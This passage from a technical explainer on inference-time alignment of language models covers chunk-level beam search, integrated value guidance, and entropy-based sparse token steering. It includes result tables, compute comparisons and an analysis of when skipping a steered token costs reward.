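Blockwise selection needed fewer samples when it started from a model already fine-tuned by DPO: K = 8 gave about the same trade-off as K = 32 from the original model. But with K = 4, plain best-of-N on the fine-tuned model did equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness. For length, blockwise selection from the original model beat best-of-N from the fine-tuned one at every K tested (4, 8 and 16).

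### Searching with several prefixes

Blockwise selection commits to one prefix after each block, whereas a value-guided tree search keeps several under consideration. The search treats each prefix as a node whose branches are possible continuations, scores the nodes it reaches, and devotes further computation to the promising ones. Mudgal and colleagues limited their search to a depth of one because large models take so much computation to run.

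Chunk-level beam search is a version that takes fairly little compute. It keeps W prefixes, extends each with K sampled chunks of L tokens, scores all W · K results and keeps the best W. With W = 1, this is blockwise selection. With a larger W, a prefix that scores second-best now can still turn out best later, but unlike a method that backtracks, the search can't recover a prefix it has dropped.

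Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Language Model Alignment via Integrated Value Guidance*, combine this search with token-by-token steering and use a different score for each. For tokens, they compare a small fine-tuned model with the same model before preference tuning, and draw the next token z from

π(z | prefix) ∝ π_ref(z | prefix) · [ π_tuned(z | prefix) / π_untuned(z | prefix) ]^w

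where w sets the strength. This is an implicit value, because no network predicts it directly. For chunks, they use an explicit value: a network trained on final rewards in the same way as CD-FUDGE.

They tested every combination on two tasks, writing positive film reviews and summarising Reddit posts. GPT-2 models with 124 million parameters supplied the values. The table gives average rewards for steering GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. The chunk search kept four prefixes with four extensions of five tokens each.

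| Value used for chunks | Value used for tokens | Film reviews | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 1.67 | −0.89 |
| None | Implicit | 4.47 | −0.60 |
| None | Explicit | 2.57 | −0.84 |
| Implicit | None | 4.54 | 0.53 |
| Explicit | None | 4.84 | 1.48 |
| Explicit | Implicit | 5.41 | 1.57 |

Token-by-token steering alone greatly improved the film reviews but hardly changed the summaries, while chunk search improved both. Liu and colleagues suggest that single words such as "like" or "dislike" can determine the sentiment of a review, whereas the quality of a summary depends on wider context. Chunk search also generates many more candidates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking further ahead.

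The implicit value worked better for tokens and the explicit one for chunks. Liu and colleagues offer no theory for this. Rohatgi and colleagues later pointed out that implicit values are consistent, which may explain their advantage on tokens, but not why the explicit value ranks chunks better.

They also tested the method on the 805 general instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0, using two prefixes, two extensions of each and chunks of 30 tokens. The figures are length-adjusted win rates against GPT-4 Turbo. Best-of-4 and the combined method used the explicit value to choose among candidates.

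| Method | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B | Mistral-7B | Mixtral-8x7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 10.0 | 16.9 | 19.5 | 25.6 |
| Best-of-4 | 12.0 | 18.7 | 22.1 | 28.7 |
| Chunk search, implicit value | 12.0 | 18.6 | 22.8 | 28.6 |
| Tokens and chunks combined | 16.5 | 20.7 | 26.5 | 33.8 |

The combination did best with every model. But the token-level part requires running two extra models at every token, and by itself it brought only modest gains on some models. Liu and colleagues therefore conclude that chunk search alone may be more efficient in practice.

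### Steering only at uncertain tokens

A more recent approach goes back to single tokens but steers only some of them. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering*, from February 2026, measures the entropy of the base model's next-token distribution:

entropy = − Σ_z π_ref(z | prefix) · log π_ref(z | prefix)

If the entropy exceeds a threshold, the method scores the ten most probable tokens and reweights them as usual. Otherwise the base model writes the token unaided. The best threshold was usually around 1.0. With natural logarithms, that is the entropy of a choice among about 2.7 equally likely tokens.

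The experiments compared entropy with other ways of choosing where to steer. Random positions did poorly. Steering only the opening tokens worked fairly well for refusing harmful requests, but not for general helpfulness. Choosing positions by how far back the model's attention reached was less reliable than choosing them by entropy.

Performance usually peaked when the method steered between 20% and 80% of tokens. GPT-4o rated responses from 1 to 10 on 100 prompts per task:

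| Model and task | Unsteered | Instruction-tuned version | All tokens steered | Uncertain tokens steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, harmful requests | 3.27 | 5.61 | 8.11 | 8.17 |
| Qwen3-4B, harmful requests | 6.63 | 8.84 | 9.56 | 9.34 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, harmful requests | 1.53 | 9.04 | 5.49 | 5.33 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, general instructions | 6.66 | 6.95 | 6.89 | 6.97 |
| Qwen3-4B, general instructions | 7.17 | 7.62 | 7.18 | 7.69 |
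| Llama-3.2-3B, general instructions | 3.99 | 7.37 | 6.09 | 6.25 |

Steering only the uncertain tokens mostly matched steering all of them, and clearly beat it only with Qwen3-4B on general instructions. Both forms of steering brought the Qwen models near, up to or above the level of their instruction-tuned versions, but left the Llama model well behind its own. The unsteered Llama model often repeated itself or copied the prompt.

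Steering about 20% of tokens roughly matched best-of-8 in most settings, and steering 20% to 40% matched a chunk search with eight candidates. Scoring ten candidates with a value model as large as the base model takes about ten model runs, so steering a fifth of the tokens adds an average of two runs per token. The paper therefore reports a fourfold reduction in compute compared with best-of-8. If the base model's own run is included, the total is three runs per token instead of eight, and the reduction is about 2.7-fold.

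This result looks more favourable to token-level steering than the 2023 experiments, but the best-of-N baselines differ. This one picked responses with the learned value model instead of the reward model. It also sampled each token from the 40 most probable instead of the top ten, which probably lowers the average quality of a weak model's candidates.

Combining sparse steering with best-of-N cut sampling time at matched quality from 58.5 to 10.7 seconds for Qwen3-1.7B and from 85.4 to 9.1 seconds for Qwen3-4B. Memory use roughly doubled because both models had to be loaded.

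### What the scorer learns

The value model in these experiments has an unusual training loss, which requires only that its scores average to the final reward over all prefixes of a response. Many sets of scores satisfy this, so no single prefix's score has to predict the final reward. In steering tests with Qwen3-1.7B, the model still beat one trained to predict the final reward from every prefix, 16.3 to 13.0 on harmful requests and 5.5 to 3.1 on general instructions.

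As evidence that the new scores assign credit correctly, the paper also inserts "Banana elephant purple." into a response and compares the scores at those words with the scores at the other tokens. When the phrase came a quarter of the way through, the scores dropped sharply at the phrase and were higher elsewhere. A prediction of the final reward should instead stay low after the phrase, because the nonsense remains in the response. The new scores therefore seem to measure the quality of the latest words more than the likely final reward. This may work well for general style and safety, but it helps little when a token's effect comes much later.

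### When skipping a token is safe

With exact soft values, steering fewer tokens could never help on the KL-regularised objective. Leaving one token to the base model adds a regret of

V(prefix) − ( average of V(prefix, z) over the base model's next tokens )

at each prefix where this happens. The difference is never negative, and for small differences in value it is roughly the variance of V(prefix, z) divided by 2β. If performance falls as a method steers more tokens, errors in the learned values are a likely cause, since every steered token adds another chance for them to do harm.

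The formula also shows that entropy is an imperfect guide to which tokens need steering. If ten synonyms are equally likely and equally good, the entropy is 2.3, but skipping the token loses nothing. Now suppose a model answers a dangerous request with a compliant opening 99% of the time and refuses 1% of the time, and the reward is 1 for refusing and 0 for complying. The entropy is 0.06, so the method wouldn't steer this token. The loss from skipping it is only 0.007 at β = 1, but 0.53 at β = 0.1. The paper acknowledges that some low-entropy tokens may have large effects later. In its experiments, harmful requests tended to raise the entropy, which helped the method steer the tokens that mattered.

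The best way to find decisive tokens would be to measure how much the values of the likely options differ, but that requires scoring the options at every step, which sparse steering is meant to avoid.

### Decisive tokens and diminishing returns

If a few tokens determine most of the reward, greedy choice may still succeed, but only if the right option scores highest at those tokens. Exact best values guarantee this, but a score that rates only the text so far may not, because a decisive token can score no higher than its alternatives until much later in the response.

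Returns can diminish even when some tokens matter much more than others, if the decisive token comes early and adds its value at once, so that later tokens add less. The opening of a refusal may work this way, whereas in a proof the large gain comes at the last step. Knowing that only a fifth of the tokens need steering isn't enough to tell which case applies.

The levelling-off in the sparse steering experiments isn't evidence of diminishing returns either. The method steers the most uncertain positions first, so the curve could flatten because the remaining positions matter less or because the scorer's errors start to outweigh its guidance. Testing for diminishing returns would require measuring how much steering a given position helps, with and without steering at earlier positions.

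Some tasks have many decisive tokens. In the example with 30 two-way choices, all 30 matter equally, and each has an entropy of 0.69. With the entropy threshold at 1.0, sparse steering would leave them all to the base model and succeed about once in a billion attempts, even with perfect values.
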